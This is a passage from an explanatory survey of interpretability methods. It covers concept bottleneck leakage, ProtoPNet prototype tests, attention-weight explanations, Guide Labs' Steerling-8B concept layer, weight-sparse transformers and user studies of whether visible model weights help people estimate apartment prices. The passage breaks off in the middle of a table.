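The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before predicting the species. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an improvised bottleneck. Rounding would remove the difference between 0.95 and 0.80 in the example above. But when Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of an ordinary concept bottleneck model trained on species labels, the accuracy of species predictions made from those scores fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. A list of 112 yes-or-no answers is long enough to identify a species, however the network arrived at them.

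*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty for the information concepts carry about the photograph, while preserving their information about the species. In tests on CUB and two other datasets, with six kinds of concept model, models trained this way had less leakage, higher class accuracy and concept predictions that were at least as good. These results are promising, but higher accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that a model uses its concepts properly. Preserving information about the species may also preserve clues unrelated to the named concept.

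*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts may influence each other and the final prediction. It measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible predictor that knows the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

On CUB, the measured leakage depends heavily on which concept labels count as true. With labels recorded for each photograph, Saralajew and colleagues' concept bottleneck model reached 58.2% accuracy, about 21 points above their best classifier that predicted species from those labels. If the labels are instead assigned by species, each species has its own list of properties, so a predictor given the true list could always name the species. The leakage would then be zero by definition, even if the network judged every concept from the bird's head.

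Leakage scores can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more information about the answer their predicted concepts contain than the true concepts do. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a design that predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concepts leak almost nothing, but they don't explain the prediction. These figures come from a single training run.

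Not everybody wants to remove leakage completely. A list of concepts may leave out something that the task requires, and a model confined to that list will make avoidable mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a proposal to add unnamed concepts as a separate channel for the extra information. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, a researcher on concept models, has argued that leakage is harmless if this channel carries everything about the answer that the named concepts miss and the information about each named concept stays in its own score.

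However, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that these conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They construct cases where the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concepts makes the predictions arbitrarily worse. The final part of the model has learned to combine the extra channel with mistaken scores, so correcting only the scores can produce a combination it handles badly.

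Verghese and colleagues are most concerned about partial corrections, since nobody is likely to check a hundred concepts. These can do harm even without leakage. If one wrong score adds 0.5 to a species' total and another takes 0.5 away, the total is right by accident, and correcting only one of them makes it wrong. Training a model to do well once all concepts are corrected doesn't reliably prevent this, so they add a penalty whenever one more correction increases the error. They report that combining the penalty with that training makes harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller, without hurting accuracy. A birdwatcher who corrects only the beak still has no guarantee that the correction won't make the prediction worse.

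### ProtoPNet: similarity to stored patches

Concept models need people to label the concepts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *This Looks Like That* with ProtoPNet, which needs only a species label for each training photograph. ProtoPNet compares parts of a new photograph with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs, and explains its classification by the similarity between these parts and patches.

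An image network first divides the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and describes each cell with a list of at least 128 numbers. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes, which are lists of the same length. If d is the distance between the list for a cell and the list for a prototype, their similarity is

similarity = ln((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, while a cell at a distance of 1 scores only 0.7. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight for each species and adds up the results. A prototype starts with a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. Later training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that the model relies mostly on what the bird resembles.

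During training, the computer replaces each prototype with the closest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so people can look at a picture of every prototype. In one example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a stored head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. With weights of 1, the two matches add 10.891 to the total for that species.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six image networks. Its accuracy ranged from 2.9 percentage points higher to 3.5 points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes.

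According to *This looks like what?* (2025), researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable because its final layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third needs testing. ProtoPNet's similarity formula measures the distance between lists of numbers from an opaque network, and patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person.

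### Similar to the network, different to the eye

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this with two experiments. In the first, they altered photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly, changing some pixels by at most 3% of the brightness range so that a prototype would match a different part of the picture. People can't see changes this small. In one case, a prototype of a head matched the bird's belly more closely than its head, although the network still classified the species correctly.

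They tried this on 200 photographs with each of two networks and counted an attempt as a success if it moved the match for any of the top five prototypes. They succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one network and 93% with the other. Training on deliberately altered images reduced the success rates to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment is more relevant in practice, because few birdwatchers need to worry about deliberate tampering with their images. Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, a common way of making image files smaller, to the training photographs of half the species. The compression left faint traces that people barely notice, and the networks learned to use them. Their accuracy was 80–82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but 45–50% on the originals.

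The explanations showed a patch of the bird next to a similar patch, without indicating that compression had made them similar. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its images of one disease came from a particular scanner. When Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed training photographs of all species, accuracy became about equal on compressed and uncompressed photographs, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely stable. But developers can use this remedy only if they already suspect that compression is the problem.

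### HIVE: can people tell when the model is wrong?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied whether people can use such explanations to decide when to rely on a model. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, testing ProtoPNet and three other methods. They hid the species names, and few participants were likely to be bird experts, so people had to judge by the explanations.

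In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. If half the predictions were wrong, they would judge about 60% of them correctly, compared with 50% by guessing at random.

In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one, so guessing would give 25%. In cases where the model itself was right, the results were:

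| Method | Explanation | Right choices |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | heat map made after training | 71.2% |
| ProtoPNet | similar patches | 54.5% |
| BagNet | heat map from the model's own evidence | 45.6% |
| ProtoTree | decision tree of patches | 33.8% |

GradCAM, the only post-hoc method in the table, did best. But when the model was wrong, people with GradCAM picked the right species in only 26.4% of cases, about as often as by guessing. Kim and colleagues didn't test ProtoPNet on such cases in this task, so the results don't show that post-hoc explanations are better at revealing mistakes. They do show that an explanation that comes from the model's own numbers isn't necessarily the most useful to people.

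Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings were not significantly related to ProtoPNet's own similarity scores, which supports Hoffmann and colleagues' point with evidence from ordinary photographs. Participants still liked having explanations, and on average they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 11 points in high-risk ones.

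*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people rate vague qualities such as similarity unreliably on fine scales, and that HIVE hid the similarity scores that ProtoPNet uses. The first objection weakens the comparison of similarity ratings but not the task of picking one species out of four. The second is harder to dismiss, because participants saw only part of the explanation. Kim and colleagues left out the details after pilot studies. A full explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights, which would probably overwhelm most people. (A later section describes experiments in which people did see a model's weights.)

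### Letting people repair the prototypes

Some later work lets people change the prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents YoursProtoP, which looks for prototypes that match several different-looking things and lets the user split them. In its user study, 54 people across three datasets, including CUB, judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old ones. Splitting prototypes addresses the mismatch between the network's similarity scores and what the user sees as similar, but more consistent prototypes may not help people notice wrong predictions.

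*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes a method for removing unwanted prototypes in real time. To test it, the researchers added misleading patches to some CUB photographs and trained a ProtoPNet on them. Users had to find and remove the 27 of its 1,509 prototypes that clearly showed the patches. People can do this without knowing anything about birds, but only because the patches are visible; they could not find the traces of JPEG compression this way.

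Experts may be able to judge prototypes that other people can't. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni trained a ProtoPNet on breast masses in mammograms and asked a radiologist about the quality of the prototypes, the clinical validity of the matches and the relevance of the explanations. He concluded that the explanations fitted a radiologist's point of view. But the JPEG experiment shows that a sensible-looking match can depend on something invisible, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn that such flaws are harder to spot in medical images than in pictures of birds. A stricter test would give radiologists a mix of right and wrong predictions, as HIVE did with birds, and count how many wrong ones they reject.

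## Language models: from attention weights to built-in concepts

An image network needs a special layer before anyone can interpret its numbers. Language models take words as input, and many calculate an attention weight for each word, which seems to make them easier to interpret. Researchers often presented these weights as explanations until experiments in 2019 cast doubt on the practice. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, instead has a layer of named concepts, much like the bird classifiers do.

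### What an attention weight computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder turns each token into a hidden state, a list of numbers that describes the token in its context. The attention mechanism gives each hidden state a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. To do this, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If the scores for "what a waste" are 0, 0 and 2.08, the results are 1, 1 and about 8, so the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The model calculates new attention weights for every text, unlike a scorecard, whose weights are fixed.

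The model uses these weights to average the hidden states. If it then decides whether a film review is positive by taking a weighted sum of the average, its log-odds are

score = Σ αₜ · eₜ

Here αₜ is the attention weight of token t, and eₜ is its evidence, the score the model would give to the token's hidden state alone. The token's contribution is αₜeₜ, but a heat map of attention weights shows only αₜ.

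Suppose the evidence for the three words is 0, 0 and −5.75. The score is 0.8 × −5.75 = −4.6, giving a 1% chance that the review is positive. If "what" had the weight of 0.8 and "waste" only 0.1, the chance would rise to 36%, so a heat map that highlights "waste" would be a fair explanation. But the encoder may already have spread the negative evidence to the neighbouring words. If all three hidden states carry evidence of −4.6, the score is −4.6 whatever the attention weights are, yet the heat map would look the same as before.

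### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to finding diagnoses in hospital notes. Their main encoder reads the text in both directions and passes information from word to word, so each word's representation probably also contained information about other words.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, which were how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word and how much it changes when the word is left out. On film reviews, Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) between attention and these measures averaged 0.37 for small changes and about 0.30 for leaving words out. On messages about hockey and baseball, both figures were around 0.1. With a simpler encoder that processes each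 word separately, the agreement for small changes in film reviews rose to about 0.65, which suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement. They don't claim that either measure gives a word's true importance, but on most tasks the two measures agreed with each other much better than with attention.

Jain and Wallace also kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. For one negative film review, the model gave a 1% chance of a positive verdict, with its attention mainly on "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and produced the same 1%. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. In some cases, such as hospital notes of patients with diabetes, a few words determine the prediction, and moving attention away from them did change it.

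Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with other measures convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model calculates its attention weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights for one text at a time and did not show that any model would produce such weights. Even if a second explanation is possible, the original may still be a good one.

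Wiegreffe and Pinter then forced a model to give every word equal attention. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) for classifying news stories fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs attention for this task, so tasks like it can't settle the dispute. They also trained imitators to copy a model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, an imitator scored 0.905 and the original 0.902, although their attention weights were almost as different as possible.

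Finally, they gave the attention weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. If the weights pick out words that matter for the task, they should help this model too. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
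| From the original model | **0.753** | 0.931 | **0.824** | **0.905** |
| From the imitator | 0.503 | **0.932** | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they are not arbitrary. The imitator's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. They helped much less than the original weights on diabetes, but just as much on anaemia.

The imitating models seem a weak argument against attention. Equally accurate models of any kind can have different explanations, as the rule lists for reoffending did, and this doesn't make either explanation false. The low agreement with other measures, which Wiegreffe and Pinter accept, is a stronger argument. A reader who sees "waste" highlighted will expect the prediction to change if the word is removed, and attention weights are a poor guide to whether it will. They are better evidence of which words are generally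 useful for a task than of why a model made a particular prediction.

Later work mostly adds to these doubts. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends instead using methods designed to measure how much each word matters. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, looked only at tasks where attention agrees with other measures of importance. They tested whether showing people attention increased their trust and reliance, and still concluded that it can't serve as an explanation. A test of whether people notice wrong predictions, like HIVE's, would be more informative. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), did not expect the debate to end soon. The models of 2019 also had a single layer of attention, while large language models have dozens, each with many sets of attention weights. By the upper layers, a hidden state may contain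 information from the whole text.

### Five conditions for an explanation

Guide Labs sets out five conditions for an explanation read from a model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Applying them to attention weights shows why it isn't enough for a number to take part in the computation:

| Condition | Requirement | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model uses the quantity to compute its output | Met |
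| Agreement | The explanation predicts, within a stated error, what a change will do to the output | Often not met, because large changes in attention may have little effect |
| Validity | The change is of a kind that training prepared the model for | Not met when someone overwrites the weights by hand |
| Interpretation | The quantity's name correctly describes what it represents | Doubtful, because the hidden state for "waste" also describes its neighbours |
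| Coverage | The quantities account for at least a stated share of the output, and the developer reports the rest | Not met, because the weights leave out the evidence |

The conditions also clarify the dispute. Jain and Wallace showed that agreement failed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the changes used to show this were not valid. Leaving out a word has a milder form of the same weakness, since these models were trained on complete texts. A fair test of agreement needs a model that was trained on the kind of change being tested.

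### A sum of named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of it is an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models. Just before the final step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, Guide Labs inserted a concept layer. This layer splits the hidden state into three parts, so the score is also a sum of three parts:

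output score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each named concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which is the model's estimate of how far the concept applies. It also has a direction, a learned list of numbers that determines how much the concept raises or lowers each word's score when fully active. The concept's contribution to a word's score is its activation times that amount. The unnamed concepts work the same way, but the model learns them without labels. They serve as the separate channel for extra information that some researchers have proposed for concept bottleneck models.

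Suppose the model is continuing a recipe and "Mediterranean cuisine" has an activation of 0.9. If the fully active concept adds 2 to the score of "olive" and 1 to that of "butter", it contributes 1.8 and 0.9. With invented numbers for the rest, the scores might be:

| | "olive" | "butter" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediterranean cuisine | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cooking instructions | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
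| Unnamed concepts | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

"Cooking instructions" makes the second-largest contribution to "olive", but it doesn't affect the choice between "olive" and "butter" because it raises both scores equally. As on the scorecard, the baseline matters. Steerling-8B's explanations rank concepts by their total contribution, over a passage, to the words the model chose. A concept that raises the scores of all the likely words could therefore rank high without affecting which of them the model chose.

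The three parts always add up exactly to the original hidden state, even if the concepts are meaningless, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. For the same reason, editing a concept changes the prediction only if the residual is held fixed. If a developer sets "Mediterranean cuisine" to zero and leaves the residual unchanged, the score of "olive" falls by exactly 1.8. If the software recalculated the residual after the edit, the residual would absorb the 1.8 and the prediction would stay the same.

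How much a reader can learn from the explanation therefore depends on coverage. Guide Labs measures coverage by adding up the absolute values of the three parts and calculating the concepts' share of the total. For Steerling-8B the average share is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. But this figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the model has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones. In the invented example, the concepts cover 87.5% of the score for "olive", but the named ones cover only 75%.

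Guide Labs tried removing the residual, which automatically raises the concepts' share to 100%, but the model's performance dropped enough that they kept it. During training, they randomly switch the residual off to reduce the model's reliance on it. To limit leakage, they also feed the final step the correct concept labels instead of the model's own activations, always at first and later half the time.

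### Why masked words make "what if?" a fair question

A user may also want to know which words of a prompt affected the output. Removing a word and running the model again may reveal little about that word's effect, because most language models learn by predicting the next token from all the earlier ones and are never trained on text with gaps. LIME and SHAP have the same problem because they also test models on artificial cases.

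Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces random tokens with a special mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. The text is divided into blocks of 64 tokens, and the number of masked tokens is chosen separately for each block, so there are gaps in the earlier text as well as in the block being generated. A prompt with a masked word therefore resembles the text the model was trained on. When a user masks a word, the drop in the output score measures how much that word mattered.

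Masking a word is different from deleting it, because the mask still shows that a word belongs there. Deleting "not" from "the soup is not hot" leaves "the soup is hot", but masking it leaves a gap that could hold "not", "very" or "still". The test therefore measures the effect of giving the model the specific word.

The scores that Guide Labs shows users come from a related method, integrated gradients. This method starts from the mask token's list of numbers, changes it in small steps into the list for the actual word, and adds up the effects on the output score. The training Guide Labs describes uses only whole words and whole masks, not the blends in between, although Guide Labs describes the steps as states the model was trained on. Masking the word therefore seems to meet the validity condition better.

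### Where the concept names come from

Guide Labs used other models to label its training text, because more than a trillion tokens were too many to label by hand. A language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, and software grouped the 14 million different tags into clusters, dropped incoherent clusters and merged duplicates. A language model then named the remaining clusters. Together with some extra labels for tone and similar properties, these made up 33,732 concepts. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to assign the concepts and used it to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

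Its labels are fairly rough. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for the concepts that came directly from the original tags. Each label applies to a whole passage, typically 150 tokens or more. Training counts a concept as detected if it is active at any one hidden token in the passage, so Steerling-8B's training doesn't specify which word should activate a concept.

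Guide Labs tested the names on people in two stages. For 100 concepts, nine people saw only the words most typical of the passages with that label and judged whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They did in 55% of responses, 27% were borderline and 17% of the lists seemed incoherent. In the second stage, eight people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts, without knowing who or what had written each name:

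| Name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Written by the language model | 3.98 |
| Written by another participant | 3.50 |
| Taken from a concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Taken from a nearby concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

The machine-written names did at least as well as human ones, and people could clearly tell them from names of related concepts. But the study covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the total. It also tested the labels that Guide Labs had put on the training text before training any model to use them, so it doesn't show that the concept labeled "Mediterranean cuisine" inside Steerling-8B represents Mediterranean cuisine.

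To check whether the concepts' names fit, Guide Labs listed the words that each concept's direction raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This is reasonable evidence that the directions point towards suitable words, but it doesn't test what makes a concept active. Leakage is therefore still possible. For example, Guide Labs describes a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender.

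### Using the concepts to steer

Because each concept has a direction, a user can try to push the model towards it. Steering adds the direction to the hidden states in several layers while the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts after the main training run, and compared it with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept appeared and for quality:

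| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.908 | **1.588** | **1.156** |
| Steering | **1.072** | 0.972 | 1.020 |

Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than the prompt did, but it produced much worse text, so the prompt did better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of steering in training, which left the model as unprepared for an added direction as an ordinary language model would be for a gap.

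Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens and included a phase of training with steering, so these figures may not hold for the finished model. But they show that a concept's contribution to the final sum can be exactly right while the concept is still a poor way to steer the model. A direction added in an earlier layer passes through the rest of the transformer, so the simple sum no longer predicts its effect.

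### What the concept layer costs

To measure how the concept layer affects prediction, Guide Labs trained small models with and without it, across a roughly 1,000-fold range of computing. The tests covered both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. As computing increased, prediction errors fell at least as fast with the layer as without it for both types. Guide Labs concludes that the layer does little harm to prediction and that the harm doesn't grow. Part of the improvement comes from the layer's shrinking share of the parameters, which fell from about 89% in the smallest models to 4% in Steerling-8B.

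Guide Labs also used the small models to predict the large one's results. Steerling-8B's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, was 2.72, slightly worse than the predicted 2.61. The concepts' share of the output rose with scale, as Guide Labs had hoped, but only to 87.6%, below the simplest forecast of 91.5%.

Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average score of similarly sized open models on standard benchmarks, though those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This is encouraging for such an unusual design. But the other models also differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. An otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the layer would be a better comparison.

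Despite its average score, the model did poorly on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, it scored only 29.8% after the main training run. Its score had started to fall around the middle of the run, when training began masking, or hiding, more than half the tokens. Guide Labs attributes the decline to this heavy masking, which suggests that masking can make missing words familiar to a model but harm it when overused. In short trials of further training, the best mixtures of text raised the score to 41.6%.

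All of these results come from the developer, and language models did much of the judging. Independent researchers could contribute most by testing how well people can interpret the concepts. For example, they could show people passages where a concept is highly active and ask them to pick its name from a list. They could also count how often the model would choose the same word using only the named concepts.

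### The layers below, and OpenAI's sparse models

Steerling-8B's concept layer explains only the last step of the model's computation. An opaque transformer computes how active each concept is, and Guide Labs does not claim that people can understand the whole model. A user can learn that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" made "olive" more likely, and can mask words in the prompt to see which ones mattered. But as with the bird classifiers, the user can't follow how the model got from the input to the concept.

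Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried instead to simplify the inside of a model. They trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each part was connected to few others. These models provide some evidence for Merry and colleagues' argument that missing connections should make a network easier to divide into meaningful pieces.

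The explanation still has to come after training. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. They then chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand, which took roughly a day each.

One circuit with nine connections selects a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. An early layer computes one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention mechanism uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Here an attention weight is part of a good explanation because Gao and colleagues also established what the mechanism responds to and what it copies, which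 the heat maps of 2019 did not show.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the prediction could have been wrong, this is a stricter test of agreement than Steerling-8B's sum, which is exact by definition.

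These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that the method will ever produce a leading model. They suggest using it to study ordinary models. In early experiments, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and used signals from the sparse model to change the ordinary model's output. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the weights remaining in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined. A programmer who wants to know why a coding assistant chose a particular bracket would still need a researcher to do the analysis first.

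## House-price experiments: what people do when shown the weights

People who see a model's weights may still not make better decisions, even when the model is easy to read because it has only two. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Seeing two weights made people better at guessing what the model would predict. It didn't make them follow its advice more closely, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting its serious mistakes.

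### One model, displayed in four ways

The model was a linear regression, based on apartments sold on New York's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015:

price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The first version of the model predicts a price of $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, which sold for $849,000. A second version kept the weights for bathrooms and square footage and added weights for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The two versions were almost equally accurate.

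For the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and randomly divided them into five groups of about 250. Four groups had a model, one for each combination of two or eight features and visible or hidden weights. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference in how the groups behaved therefore had to come from the display.

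People first practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose a convenient comparison afterwards. They measured three things:

| Ability | Measure |
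|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Distance between the person's guess and the model's prediction |
| Following the model | Distance between the person's price and the model's prediction, for ten ordinary apartments |
| Correcting its mistakes | The same distance for two unusual apartments, where a larger distance is better |

The unusual apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the high weight on bathrooms inflated their predicted prices. One had a single bedroom and two bathrooms. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million for it, but it had sold for $649,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Both versions of the model predicted about $1.5 million for it, because neither adjusts the value of a bathroom for the number of bedrooms.

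### Better guesses about the model, but not better prices

As the researchers had expected, people who saw two weights predicted the model best. Those who saw eight weights predicted it worst of the four groups, behind even those who saw none. They also deviated most from the model's predictions on ordinary apartments and made the largest errors in price. The researchers hadn't preregistered these comparisons for the eight-weight group, but the second experiment gave the same pattern.

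A planned comparison tested whether people followed a model with two visible weights more closely than one with eight hidden weights, and it found no significant difference. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a model made more accurate estimates than people without one, but less accurate estimates than the model itself, so following it more closely would have helped them.

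For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups didn't differ significantly in their distance from the model's prediction, although people who saw the weights ended up further from the real price. All four groups with a model overestimated the prices of both apartments compared with the group that had none.

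The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and with prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused anyone. The main results were the same. In the first experiment, people had also reported slightly more confidence (0.25 points on a five-point scale) in the model with two visible weights than in the one with eight hidden weights. That difference was not significant in the second experiment, and it did not appear in the prices people gave in either experiment.

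In the third experiment, 1,000 new people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. They then saw the predictions and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a standard measure of how far people move towards a recommendation:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and moves to $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also didn't differ significantly between people who used a model with two visible weights and people who used one with eight hidden weights. But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes.

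A small trial before this experiment suggests that people learn from visible weights. Participants gave a first estimate for each apartment just before seeing the model's prediction, and those who saw two weights gave estimates closer to the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had learned the price per bathroom from earlier apartments and were applying it themselves. That helps with an ordinary apartment, but it would lead them to repeat the model's mistake on one with three bathrooms.

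### Testing the overload explanation

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights made mistakes harder to correct. The first is information overload, in which the numbers distract people from the apartment's odd layout. The second is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or given. People who saw two weights could work out that the model would predict a very high price, and may have anchored on that guess when they estimated the price themselves. People who saw no weights seemed to assume that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Anchoring on that lower guess may have helped them.

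The fourth experiment, with 800 new people, used only the two-feature model and did not ask them to guess its prediction. When an apartment was unusual, the experiment warned half of them in red text that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was odd and asked them to take this into account. The test included the earlier three-bathroom apartment and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the model predicted $1.14 million.

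As before, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated prices for both apartments when there was no message. With the message, both groups corrected the model more, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. There was almost no difference for the three-bathroom apartment from the earlier experiments (p = 0.996). For the smaller apartment, seeing the weights may still have done some harm (p = 0.101).

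Anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation, since the harm appeared even when nobody had to guess. Two weights and a constant are not much information, which weakens the case for overload. People may instead have found the high price more convincing when they could see the sum that produced it. Before the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had considered that people might follow a model more if they understood it. A warning about the layout would help under either explanation. An experiment could separate the two by showing some people just as many numbers, all unrelated to the prediction.

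The researchers recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until they ask to see them. Warnings require software that can recognise unusual cases, but in the experiment the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. The third experiment gives some support to asking for an estimate first, but it also differed from the first two in other ways, such as having a shorter practice phase.

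The participants were not estate agents, and they received a flat payment regardless of accuracy. A professional with something at stake might look more carefully at a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Seeing the $350,000 bathroom weight made it harder for participants to correct the model's flaw, but it helped one group of experts, the researchers, to find it. They designed the unusual apartments after noticing how much the model would overvalue an extra bathroom, and they expect this would have been harder with an opaque model.

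### When a correct weight gives the wrong idea

The version with eight features had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues worry that some people took this for an error. The weight is for comparing apartments with the same floor area and the same numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those, an extra room leaves less space for the others, so the negative weight doesn't mean that buyers dislike rooms. A reader needs to know what is being compared to interpret a weight, just as they need to know the units and baselines on a scorecard.

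An extreme case is a suppressor variable, a feature that says nothing about the outcome by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. The standard example has two features:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

If the aim is to predict the signal, the perfect model is

y = x₁ − x₂

Its weights are 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that reading these weights as measures of importance makes the two features seem to contribute equally, although x₂ contains only noise.

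Suppose a baker weighs flour in a bowl. The scale's reading, x₁, is the weight of the flour plus the bowl, and x₂ is the weight of the bowl. The baker uses two bowls and two amounts of flour, in every combination:

| Flour (g) | Bowl, x₂ (g) | Reading, x₁ (g) | x₁ − x₂ (g) |
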